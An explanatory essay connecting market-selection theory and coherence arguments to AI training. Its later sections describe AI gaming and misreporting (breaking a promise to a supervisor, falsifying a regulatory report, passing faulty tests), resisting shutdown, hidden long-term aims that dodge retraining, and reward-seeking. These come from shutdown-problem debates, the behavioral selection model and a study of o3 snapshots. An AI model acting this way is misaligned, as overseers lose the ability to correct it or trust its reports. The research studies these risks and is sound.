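Investors with wrong beliefs may still affect prices even after they lose nearly everything. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) proved in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that survival and influence on prices are separate, although Friedman and many after him had assumed that they go together.

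In a 2004 draft, Kogan and colleagues give an example with a stock that will pay a dividend between zero and $1, and a bond that will certainly pay $1. If everybody has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the stock is worth half as much as the bond. The example then adds a trader with very little wealth who wants income mainly if the dividend is disastrously low, and who buys almost all the income available in that case. Everyone else would then have next to nothing in a disaster, so they place a very high value on the bond, which would still pay $1 when the stock paid almost nothing. As the trader's wealth shrinks toward zero, the stock's price approaches a quarter of the bond's, down from half.

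The trader has this effect because income in a disaster is scarce and a small purchase uses up most of it. Anyone who bets on rarer events than other people do, such as a pessimist about the economy, can have a similar effect. Kogan and colleagues also use this point against a 1991 argument by De Long and colleagues, which assumed that noise traders with negligible wealth do not affect prices.

How common the effect is depends on how it is defined. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) uses a stricter definition and lets investors consume in every period, not only at the end. If all investors have the same preferences, and either total income or relative risk aversion stays within limits, those with worse forecasts neither survive nor affect prices in the long run. Without such limits, the hypothesis fails in general. An investor's influence then depends on how much their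 share of consumption fluctuates, and a tiny share can fluctuate greatly relative to its size.

### Growth, slowness and other preferences

The theorems assume a limit on total income, which excludes an economy that grows forever. In a growing economy, people whose marginal utility falls quickly as they get richer have less reason to save, because they expect to be well off later anyway. Blume and Easley derive a new index for this case, which subtracts relative risk aversion times the growth rate. If the economy grows by 3 percent a period, an investor with a relative risk aversion of 1 gains about 0.03 a period on one whose risk aversion is 2. An investor who believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 loses only 0.020 a period, so the first investor would win with that wrong belief even if the second investor's belief were correct.

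*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) examines a model of this kind, in which some investors are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. Even slight differences in preferences can allow an irrational investor to dominate while their beliefs remain far from the truth. Investors with wrong beliefs vanish when all investors have the same preferences, but in Yan's calibrations this process is "excessively slow".

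As a rough calculation, suppose economic growth averages 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and an investor believes the average is 2.5 percent. For normally distributed growth, the Kullback-Leibler distance is the squared error divided by twice the variance, which is 0.25/18, or about 0.014 a year. With logarithmic utility, this investor's wealth relative to an accurate investor's takes about 50 years to halve and about 500 years to fall a thousandfold. Wealth would shift much sooner between investors betting on something that pays out every day. The theorems describe where wealth ends up after enough bets, but investors get only a few chances to bet on some of the most important quantities in an economy.

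The result can disappear under a different type of preferences. Standard preferences use one number for both how much an investor dislikes risk and how unwilling they are to shift consumption from one period to another. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička 2020) studies preferences that let the two vary separately, which many models of asset prices now use. With plausible parameter values, investors with accurate and inaccurate beliefs can coexist forever, or the less accurate ones can take over.

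Saving is again the mechanism. An investor with unusual beliefs thinks the market has mispriced many assets, and so expects high returns. If that expectation makes the investor save much more, the extra saving can make up for a bad portfolio and, as Borovička puts it, the investor can "outsave" extinction. When the accurate investor is poor, the other's mistakes determine prices, so the accurate investor can survive in the same way and neither disappears.

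QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on this work, gives formulas for the boundary between these outcomes. They become simple when investors disagree only about a side bet that doesn't affect the economy's total income. An investor with wrong beliefs then survives against an accurate one if

s > 1 + 1/γ

where γ is relative risk aversion and s is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how strongly people shift consumption to later periods when returns rise. With standard preferences, s always equals 1/γ, so the condition can never hold and the investor vanishes, as in Sandroni's theorem. With s = 1.5 and γ = 10, it holds however wrong the investor is.

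### Crowds and luck

Selection can also make prices less accurate by eliminating investors whose errors offset those of others. Suppose the chance of A is 0.6, and two equally rich and equally patient investors believe it is 0.5 and 0.7. The price starts at 0.6. But the belief of 0.5 is slightly closer to the truth by the Kullback-Leibler measure, so its holder eventually owns almost everything and the price converges to 0.5. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the most accurate investor, it loses whatever accuracy came from opposite errors canceling out. The paper's remedy is to let some investors base their beliefs partly on the market consensus.

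If two investors' errors are equally large, neither wins. Suppose the true chance is 0.5, and the investors believe 0.4 and 0.6. Their relative wealth follows a random walk with no trend. Each will repeatedly go from owning nearly everything to owning nearly nothing and back, and the price will keep moving between 0.4 and 0.6.

A crowd with enough different beliefs can do better than this. In *Market selection in large economies*, Massari (2019) imagines an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Each period somebody draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. Skilled investors see what is in the urn before every draw, so they always know the chance of red. There is also a continuum of unskilled investors, each with a fixed belief about that chance, and their beliefs are spread over the whole range from zero to one.

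The share of red balls eventually settles at a value determined by chance. Some unskilled investors will turn out to have believed in a number very close to that value. As these investors get richer, the unskilled group's bets come to match those of a Bayesian who has watched every draw. The group predicts as well as the skilled investors, even though every member has the wrong model of the urn.

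If relative risk aversion is below 1, the unskilled group also saves more, because each member expects high returns from the outcomes they believe in. The skilled investors then lose all their wealth in the long run, with a probability as close to one as we like. The loss is slow, and with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, their consumption relative to the unskilled group's falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of draws. The survivors are the unskilled investors who happened to pick the right number, and prices still become correct.

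## Does a market behave like one agent with one goal?

People often say that a market expects a recession or wants lower interest rates. Talking about expectations has some basis, since prices can move just as a Bayesian learner's predictions would, even when no investor ever changes their mind. Talking about wants would have a basis too if the coherence argument were right. According to that argument, a system must act as if it maximized a single expected utility function if nobody can take its money without giving something in return. Financial markets are a good test because they are among the hardest systems to exploit in this way.

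### The argument from money pumps

The pizza eater who pays a penny to end up with the same slice is caught in what philosophers call a money pump. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* gives another example, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers being in San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If they will pay $20 for the taxi ride to each city they prefer, they lose $60 every time they go around and are always willing to go again.

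Omohundro and later Eliezer Yudkowsky turned examples like this into a prediction about advanced AI. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the steps. The starting point is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, and shows that an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

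- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough, but not if it is large enough.
- Independence: an agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a 50 percent chance of tea to a 50 percent chance of coffee, if the other half of the gamble is the same.

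The next step is the claim that an agent who violates any of these axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. On this argument, developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and a competent system won't accept such trades, so it will satisfy all four axioms and act like an expected utility maximizer. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) gives a recent version in which competition may select for agents that look like maximizers "even if they were not designed that way".

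### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that no theorem proves the claim this argument depends on. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about which preferences fit a utility function, and it involves no trades or losses. Leonard Savage's later theorem has the same form, but it also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

Other results do involve losses, but they concern beliefs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain and also a 60 percent chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 to get $1. This is a good reason to have consistent probabilities, but it doesn't limit what the person may want. The complete class theorem in statistics comes closest to supporting the argument, because it links maximizing expected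 utility to avoiding dominated choices, meaning choices for which some available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Whether this shows that "there are no coherence theorems" depends partly on what counts as a coherence theorem. The substantive question is whether each axiom can be supported separately by a money pump. Bales finds that continuity can't. Consider an agent that prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, but would never accept any risk of death to get $2 instead of $1. If it holds a gamble that pays $2 with a small chance of death, it will pay a penny to exchange the gamble for a certain $1.99, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. That is strange, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets rid of a risk of death in return for its penny.

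### Remembering what one turned down

Completeness matters more, because without it there is no single utility function, and the usual money-pump arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. The economist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026).

An agent with incomplete preferences has a gap between some options, which is different from being indifferent. Suppose you can't choose between a piano and a boat. If you were indifferent, an extra $100 with the piano would make you choose it. If you still couldn't choose with an extra $100 on either option, you have a gap.

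Gaps in preferences also seem to create a money pump. You own a piano and $100, and somebody offers you a boat for both. You have no preference either way, so you might accept. Then they offer you just the piano for the boat. Again you have no preference, so you might accept. You now have the piano but not the $100, which is worse than what you started with.

Thornley answers that nothing forced you to make the second trade. You can follow the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one you turned down earlier. You already gave up the piano plus $100, so you refuse the piano alone and keep the boat. This rule doesn't require you to act against any preference, because you never preferred the piano to the boat.

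Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turned this idea into a formal rule and proved that agents who follow it avoid sure losses and plans dominated by other available plans. The proofs cover decisions with both known and uncertain outcomes. The rule doesn't guarantee protection against options the agent didn't foresee, but neither do complete preferences.

The rule makes choices depend on history. Someone who had the boat all along might trade it for the piano, but someone who gave up the piano and $100 to get the boat will not. An observer who sees only the boat and the offer can't tell whether the owner will accept. Markets' choices also depend on history, but for a different reason.

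### Two customers and a merchant

Suppose Ann and Ben trade with a merchant who buys and sells tea and biscuits at posted prices. Each has coherent preferences. Ann always wants four packets of tea for every packet of biscuits, Ben always wants the reverse, and neither has any use for packets beyond those proportions.

Suppose tea and biscuits each cost $1 a packet, and Ann and Ben have $50 between them. If Ann has $40 and Ben has $10, together they buy 34 packets of tea and 16 of biscuits. If Ben has the $40, they buy 16 of tea and 34 of biscuits. The prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so the merchant can't predict from these alone what the pair will buy.

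The single-agent view could still hold if the pair, taken as one agent, were indifferent between the two baskets. To rule this out, suppose Ann starts with 18 packets of tea instead of money, and Ben with 18 packets of biscuits. They sell what they have to the merchant and buy what they want.

| Prices | Value of Ann's tea | Value of Ben's biscuits | What they buy in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea $2, biscuits $1 | $36 | $18 | 19 tea, 16 biscuits |
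| Tea $1, biscuits $2 | $18 | $36 | 16 tea, 19 biscuits |

Their total wealth is $54 at both sets of prices. At the first prices, the second basket would have cost only $51, so a single buyer who chose the first basket must have preferred it. At the second prices, the first basket would have cost $51, so the same buyer must have preferred the second. No utility function over total amounts of tea and biscuits fits both choices, as long as having more of both is better. The pair buys more tea when tea is expensive, because the higher price makes Ann richer and she likes tea.

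The merchant can't profit from this inconsistency, however. Suppose Ann and Ben trade at the first prices, and the merchant then switches to the second. They won't trade again, no matter how often the merchant switches prices, because both already have the proportions they want. They keep 19 packets of tea and 16 of biscuits, although they would have had 16 and 19 if the second prices had come first.

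Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, a single imaginary consumer whose choices match the market's totals. *Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, uses financial markets as the main example of a system that nobody can exploit but that generally has no utility function. The distribution of wealth is a hidden variable, so two markets with the same prices today can respond differently to the same offer tomorrow because different people have become rich in each.

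### How little the members' rationality implies

If all consumers are rational, their total excess demand, which is the amount of each good they want minus the amount they already own, has a few general properties. Small changes in prices cause small changes in demand, doubling all prices leaves demand unchanged, and the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell. In the early 1970s the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that these are essentially the only properties total excess demand must have. As long as there are at least as many consumers as goods and no price is close to zero, any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some group of rational consumers.

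So even if we know that every member of an economy maximizes a utility function, we can infer almost nothing about whether the economy as a whole does. The theorem is consistent with Becker's result that even random consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, because Becker kept each consumer's income fixed. In the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, as in the example with Ann and Ben, a change in prices also changes how income is distributed.

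The theorem is about what can happen, and real economies may be more orderly than the worst case. W. M. Gorman identified the main exception in 1953. If everybody would spend an extra dollar the same way, moving a dollar from one person to another doesn't change total demand for any good, and the market acts like one consumer. Ann and Ben don't meet this condition, because Ann would spend most of an extra dollar on tea and Ben most of it on biscuits. Rich and poor households also spend extra money differently, so the exact condition is unlikely to hold in a real economy, though it may hold well enough for some purposes.

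### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth proposed another way to model such systems, as committees that accept a change only if no member objects. Suppose two people share a pizza, and one cares only about having pepperoni on it while the other cares only about having mushrooms. If they have pepperoni, the first vetoes a swap to mushrooms, and if they have mushrooms, the second vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They will swap either pizza for one with both toppings. No series of swaps they accept among these three pizzas can bring them back to one they gave up.

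Such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles, if there are finitely many options. Each member has their own utility function, and the group prefers one option to another only if no member would be worse off. The pizza case needs two members, and more complicated patterns of gaps need more.

Wentworth left open whether this extends to uncertainty. Nau had already reached a similar result in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006). He dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and found that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, then represents the agent's preferences. But Nau assumed the remaining axioms, whereas Wentworth hoped to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the system.

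A market resembles this committee when an outsider offers it a trade, because the traders can accept if they can divide the result so that none of them loses. It is less like a committee when its members trade with one another, because traders can veto only the trades they take part in. A baker who cuts prices can ruin the baker across the street. A gap in preferences also doesn't prove that a system is a committee, since a single agent might fail to compare two options because it lacks information or time to think.

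### Would the members strike a deal?

A committee whose members each have a veto can't be drained of money, but it can reject deals that together would make every member richer. Suppose an outsider offers Ann and Ben two deals. In one, Ann pays $1 and Ben receives $3. In the other, Ben pays $1 and Ann receives $3. Ann vetoes the first deal and Ben vetoes the second, but accepting both would have made each of them $2 richer.

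Sensible people would notice this and agree to accept both. They could agree even if only one offer will arrive, chosen by a coin toss. If both promise in advance to accept whichever comes, each has an equal chance of gaining $3 or losing $1, so each expects to gain $1. With enough such promises, they will accept any offer that increases their combined money, and so act like one agent with one goal.

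Wentworth came to think that this is a serious problem for incomplete preferences in general. In 2023 he and David Lorell argued that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to make dominated choices. In the committee picture, the members would gain by making deals that fill the gaps, and an agent with the same gaps would likewise have reason to commit itself to filling them. Petersen's theorems were a response to this argument.

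The dispute matters in practice because Thornley wanted to use gaps to solve the shutdown problem. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes this as the problem of designing agents that shut down when somebody presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what it can achieve with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing. An indifferent agent would leave the button alone, but a slight improvement to either outcome would end its indifference. A gap can remain after a small improvement, just as an extra $100 doesn't settle the choice between the piano and the boat.

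In a discussion of Petersen's theorems, Wentworth objected that the agent might pick a plan at the start and then act as if its preferences were complete. If the button stays unpressed in that plan, the agent might defend the plan against its operators. Petersen replied that what matters is whether the agent cares, before it chooses, which plan it ends up with, and that other parts of Thornley's design are meant to stop it from interfering with the button. Petersen also proved a limit on how far repeated choices can fill gaps in an agent's preferences. If pianos compare only with other pianos and boats only with other boats, the agent will always remain free to choose between at least one piano and one boat. Wentworth mainly wanted to know whether a capable agent's observable choices would still show the gap. Petersen doubted that choices reveal preferences so directly and saw nothing in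 the results to suggest that the rule would make agents harder to shut down, but had not yet worked out how it would combine with the rest of Thornley's design.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) then gave a version of the coherence argument without trades or money pumps. If an agent can move to any of several rooms at every step, and only the room it ends in matters, then always staying put, whichever room it starts in, is optimal only if all the rooms are equally good. If one room were better, an optimal agent would move there from the others.

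The theorem avoids the common objection that a utility function can fit any behavior, because that is true only if the function may reward each step along the way, which the theorem doesn't allow. But the theorem covers only situations without uncertainty, and it doesn't show that the agent loses anything. The agent that stays put behaves like the pizza committee, which keeps its current topping because its members disagree about which is better. Wentworth and Lorell show that no useful utility function over final rooms describes such an agent, and Thornley could accept this. Bales, who is more interested in predicting an AI system's behavior than in how it decides, suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for prediction, but does not defend this in detail.

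*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends incomplete preferences and criticizes the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. People who compare two answers generally have to pick one, so the data can't record that they find the answers incomparable. Thorstad, however, argues that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", or loss of model performance.

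An agent can have gaps and still avoid every certain loss, as Thornley claims, but it may miss gains it could have had by making commitments, as Wentworth and Lorell claim. How much this matters depends on the competition. Alchian's firms survived as long as they didn't keep making losses, and an agent with gaps could survive on the same terms. If rivals take every gain and use it to expand, an agent that misses gains may not survive. AI Impacts describes coherence as a pressure on minds, which may be so weak that it often makes no difference.

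### What survives irrational members

Unlike Ann and Ben, many real consumers are irrational. *Irrationality-proofness* (Mandler, 2013) examines which desirable properties of a competitive market survive when some participants make mistakes. In the paper's model, irrational consumers may buy anything that uses up their budget, much like Becker's random consumers, and irrational firms may do anything that doesn't bankrupt them.

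| Property | How much irrationality it withstands |
|---|---|
| Nobody can gain unless somebody else loses (Pareto efficiency) | None: one irrational member can break it |
| The economy can't produce more of one thing without giving up something else | Some irrational firms, under two conditions |
| Nobody can make a risk-free profit from mispriced assets | Everybody but one trader |
| Rational consumers can't do better using only their own goods | Any number of irrational members |

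One shopper's mistake can keep an economy from being Pareto efficient. If one person buys pears by mistake but prefers apples, and a neighbor with apples likes both equally, a swap would help the first person without hurting the neighbor.

The last property is much more robust. Suppose the rational consumers own goods worth $300 at market prices. Anything a rational consumer likes better than what they bought must cost more than they could spend, or they would have bought it. Anything they like equally well must cost at least as much as what they bought. So an arrangement that makes one of them better off and none of them worse off would cost more than $300, and they can't assemble it from goods worth $300. Other people's choices affect this argument only through prices. Mandler also shows that the rational consumers usually benefit from trading with the irrational ones, in the sense that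 at least one rational consumer would be worse off if they left to form their own economy.

For production, the first condition is that the rational firms can make anything the irrational ones can, just as cheaply. The second is roughly constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. If rational bakers can make any number of loaves at $2 each, the price can't stay above $2, because they would keep expanding. A baker who spends $2.40 on each loaf then loses 40 cents a loaf and goes out of business. Mandler points out that the inefficient baker can survive if regular government payments, such as compensation for a policy change, cover the losses. Large gaps in productivity among real firms suggest that the conditions often don't hold.

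A single alert trader can eliminate a risk-free profit, though in practice that trader also needs enough money to take advantage of it. This may be why financial markets are harder to exploit than their traders' judgment would suggest. Pareto efficiency, by contrast, requires everyone to choose well.

These properties depend on the market's rules as well as its members. Economists have designed games that produce the same outcomes as a competitive market if everyone is rational. In one of the best known, by Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Andrew Postlewaite, a single irrational player typically leaves the game with no equilibrium. Mandler shows that other games can avoid this weakness.

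### Efficient outcomes do not add up to a goal

A market can clearly optimize in the weakest sense, by reaching outcomes that score high on a measure such as allocative efficiency. It can also recover from a disturbance, but it usually settles on a different outcome. If a thief gives half of Ann's tea to Ben, trade with the merchant will again leave both with the proportions they want, but between them they will hold less tea and more biscuits than if there had been no theft. An agent that wanted the original outcome would try to get the tea back, but in the market only Ann has a reason to.

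The same fact explains why efficiency doesn't imply a unified goal. An outcome is efficient if nothing is wasted, and many different outcomes meet that standard. Ann could have nearly everything, or Ben could, or they could share equally. Under standard assumptions, each efficient outcome maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities, so an observer can always find a goal that the market seems to have pursued. But the weights depend on who was rich to begin with, so a different initial distribution of wealth would have given the market a different apparent goal.

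A market therefore meets the third standard, that its choices fit one utility function, only in special cases, such as when everybody spends extra money the same way or the members have bound themselves with enough contracts. The fourth standard requires planning and resistance to interference. Traders plan, and some will lobby against a new tax, but they do so for their own reasons and often against one another. For example, Ann and Ben would take opposite sides on a tea tax that funded a subsidy for biscuits.

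## What the training of AI models selects for

A market can be efficient without having a goal, and the same might be true of an AI model. A large language model, the kind of AI that writes text and code, has billions of parameters. None of them aims at anything, yet the trained model can solve hard problems. Nobody has to decide what a market should optimize, but AI developers choose a score and adjust the model's parameters to raise it, so we know what training optimizes. That doesn't tell us whether the trained model has goals of its own or, if it does, whether they match the score.

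### Selection among answers

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or another AI model that judges answers. In GRPO, a common RL method, the model produces several answers to the same question. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the average and lowers the probability of those below it.

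Training selects among the model's possible answers. Their probabilities must add up to one, so one answer can gain probability only if others lose it, much as one investor can gain a larger share of a fixed total only if others' shares shrink. Training does not select among the parameters, because all of them are still there at the end.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for how this selection changes a model's behavior. A trait is any measurable property of an answer, such as whether it flatters the user. If the amount of the trait in each answer is fixed, then after one training step

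change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of these 4 percent more likely and each of the others 4 percent less likely. The covariance is 0.02, so flattery rises from 50 to 52 percent of answers.

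Biologists call this the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe natural selection. It also fits the market in which investors never change their beliefs. In that market, the trait is an investor's belief, the average trait is the price, and ω is the belief divided by the price. When two equally rich investors believe 0.6 and 0.5 and state A occurs, the covariance is about 0.0045, so the price rises from 0.55 to about 0.5545.

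Training can keep the ranking of variants stable more easily than a market can, because a grader can apply one standard throughout. A stable ranking is one of the three conditions for selection to imitate optimization. The other two may still not be met, because RL can't reinforce an answer the model never tries, and a grader may reward things its developers did not intend.

### Traits that nobody asked for

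Selection for one trait can spread others. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues looked for the same effect in a small language model they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the grader rewarded only correct answers, whatever the suggestion. In different versions of the experiment, the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

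In a test after 100 training steps, the models answered 512 questions that came with wrong suggestions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on models trained with less accurate suggestions or none.

The difference probably reflects how much copying improved the score. A blind guess among four options is right 25 percent of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gains by copying suggestions that are right half the time, but gains nothing if they are right only a quarter of the time. Copying therefore raised the score itself, unlike the foxes' ears, which were a harmless side effect. The grader could not distinguish a copied answer from a calculated one.

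The equation estimated how much copying had spread to within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 would mean that the suggestion completely determined the answer. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 patterns of activity inside another model as it trained on word problems, and the correlation between estimated and observed changes was 0.98. These results show that the equation accurately accounts for changes after they happen. They don't show that anyone can forecast a model's traits, because calculating ω requires the model as it is after the training step.

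The arithmetic model did not need a goal to do any of this. A habit of copying suggestions is enough, and it will raise or lower the model's score depending on who makes them.

### What a good score requires a model to know

In 2021 John Wentworth, who later proposed the room theorem with David Lorell, suggested a general research program for questions like these. Its aim was to prove selection theorems, which state what kind of agent a process such as evolution, AI training or competition for profit will favor. The Kelly rule provides one, since repeated reinvestment favors bettors who act as if they maximized the logarithm of their wealth. The coherence argument was meant to provide another. Wentworth thought existing theorems assumed too much to apply to real agents, and he wanted better ones that covered how an agent represents the world as well as its goals.

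Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several theorems about an agent's model of the world. Earlier results had shown that an agent can use such a model to act as well as possible, but not that it has to. Nayebi's theorems start from an agent with low average regret, which is the gap between what the agent achieves and what the best possible agent would achieve, averaged over a range of tasks.

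The proofs turn predictions into bets. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets on whether a machine will jam, and a correct bet pays $1. The machine jams 20 percent of the time if somebody has oiled it and 80 percent of the time otherwise. The better bet earns 80 cents on average and the worse one 20 cents, so choosing the worse one costs 60 cents on average. If the agent's regret, meaning its average loss from choosing worse bets, is no more than 3 cents per bet, it can choose the worse bet at most 5 percent of the time. Its choices must therefore depend on the oil, so something inside the agent must track whether the machine has been oiled.

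If the chances of a jam were 49 and 51 percent instead, the worse bet would cost only 2 cents. The agent could choose that bet every time and stay within the limit, so the theorem would not require the agent to know anything about oil. To keep its regret low, an agent needs to make only the distinctions that matter for its tasks.

Nayebi shows that when an agent can see everything relevant, low regret makes it possible to recover from the agent an approximate table of how its actions change the world. When the agent can't see everything relevant, it also needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs. An agent that saw somebody oil the machine an hour ago, and can't see the oil now, has to remember that the machine was oiled. The theorems apply to agents that act partly at random and make mistakes, as well as to ideal maximizers.

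They don't establish what goals a system has, because the payoffs come from the tasks. A doctor who wants patients to recover and one who wants only the bonus for each recovery both need to know which drug works. So we have good reason to expect training to produce a model of the world, which is part of what the fourth sense of optimizing requires. This doesn't tell us whether the trained system uses that model to pursue a goal of its own, or whether it would resist interference.

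### Different aims, same score

In December 2025, AI safety researchers proposed the behavioral selection model, a framework for reasoning about the goals of AI models. It treats a trained network as a collection of patterns, each of which makes some actions more likely in some situations. For example, a cleaning robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any trash it sees. If reaching for trash earns a high score, training strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, including this pattern. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it favors cause training to reinforce it.

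Some patterns favor whatever action the system expects to lead to a certain result, and these are close to what we ordinarily call motives. Consider a model that writes code and whose score depends on how many tests the code passes and how much a second AI model likes it. At least three different sets of motives could lead to the highest possible score:

| What drives the model | Why it scores well in training | What it might do if offered a high score for openly harmful behavior |
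|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking: it wants a high score | It does whatever it expects the grader to reward | Accept |
| A hidden long-term aim, such as making paperclips for decades | A high score helps it reach the real world with its aim intact | Refuse, so that developers don't retrain it |
| A patchwork of habits, such as passing tests and pleasing judges | Each habit suits some part of the training | Depends on which habit the offer triggers |

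Developers usually want a model to be motivated to do what people ask, but a model with that motive may score lower than one that aims to pass the tests. If one test in 20 is faulty and requires a wrong result, a model that always writes correct code passes 95 percent of the tests, while a model that works out what the tests require can pass them all. Each such grading mistake slightly favors caring about the tests instead of the task.

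Motives that resemble reward-seeking don't all survive training equally well, and how well one survives can depend on what the model is able to do. Suppose a model wants to see a high number in the file where developers record its scores. Training will reinforce this motive if writing good code is the only way to raise the number. But if the model learns to edit the file without affecting the score that training uses, training will no longer reinforce the motive.

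### What was plausible before training

Since the three sets of motives can earn the same score, the outcome depends on how likely each was to begin with. Suppose that before RL, a patchwork of habits determines 90 percent of a model's actions, reward-seeking 9 percent and a hidden aim 1 percent. If all three do equally well in every task, training exerts no pressure to change these proportions. Similarly, evidence doesn't change a Bayesian's relative confidence in hypotheses that make identical predictions, and a market doesn't change investors' shares of wealth if they all place the same bets.

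A model that has learned from human writing will start out with many ordinary human habits, and may keep them if RL is light. But one general motive could take fewer parameters to represent than hundreds of separate habits. The number of possible hidden aims also makes one more likely, because almost any long-term aim would give a model a reason to score well in training. But it takes a model longer to reason from a distant aim to the next line of code than to act on a habit or a direct interest in the score.

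Nobody has reliably quantified any of this. The behavioral selection model is most useful for showing which arguments can't work. A high score doesn't show whether a model has a hidden aim. A developer who responds to bad behavior with more training may only teach a reward-seeker what the new grader rewards.

Developers also examine the finished model and decide whether to train it again, which adds a second round of selection with a different standard. Reward-seeking is easier to catch in this round than a hidden aim, because a reward-seeker will do something harmful if developers offer it a high score for doing so. A model with a hidden aim would have a reason to decline, if it were capable enough to recognize the offer as a test.

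### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that tries to help its users will act alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes. They further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The choice doesn't affect how the code runs, so if the two copies write different code, their beliefs about the grader and the users probably explain the difference.

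The method requires the grader's and users' preferences to conflict. In early trials, the documents covered only one party's preferences, and models inferred that everybody else agreed, so a model that switched to single quotation marks might have been trying to please its users. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in each task's instructions because capable models often recognize such a statement as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want to see.

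To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please its graders, one to please its users and one to please the leadership of OpenAI, which made the model. The method identified the right party in nearly all comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the original model's own leaning toward graders and to weaker training of that version. If they are wrong, the method may somewhat exaggerate reward-seeking, but a constant exaggeration couldn't produce a trend over training.

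They found such a trend in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They took four snapshots from one of its RL runs, which included no safety training, and made 36 versions of each snapshot with different beliefs. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader on average, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

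Another experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't complete the task without the tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and the company's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

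| Snapshot | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 24% | 40% |
| Late in RL | 9% | 87% |

Belief in a grader that rewards completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and raised them nearly 70-fold late in training. In one transcript, the late snapshot's reasoning included both that the leadership treats any lie as a failure and that the model is usually graded on passing tests. The model then made the promise and broke it. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

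This change would have been harder to see in the models' written reasoning. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots both reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but they differed in how strongly their actions depended on their beliefs about the grader.

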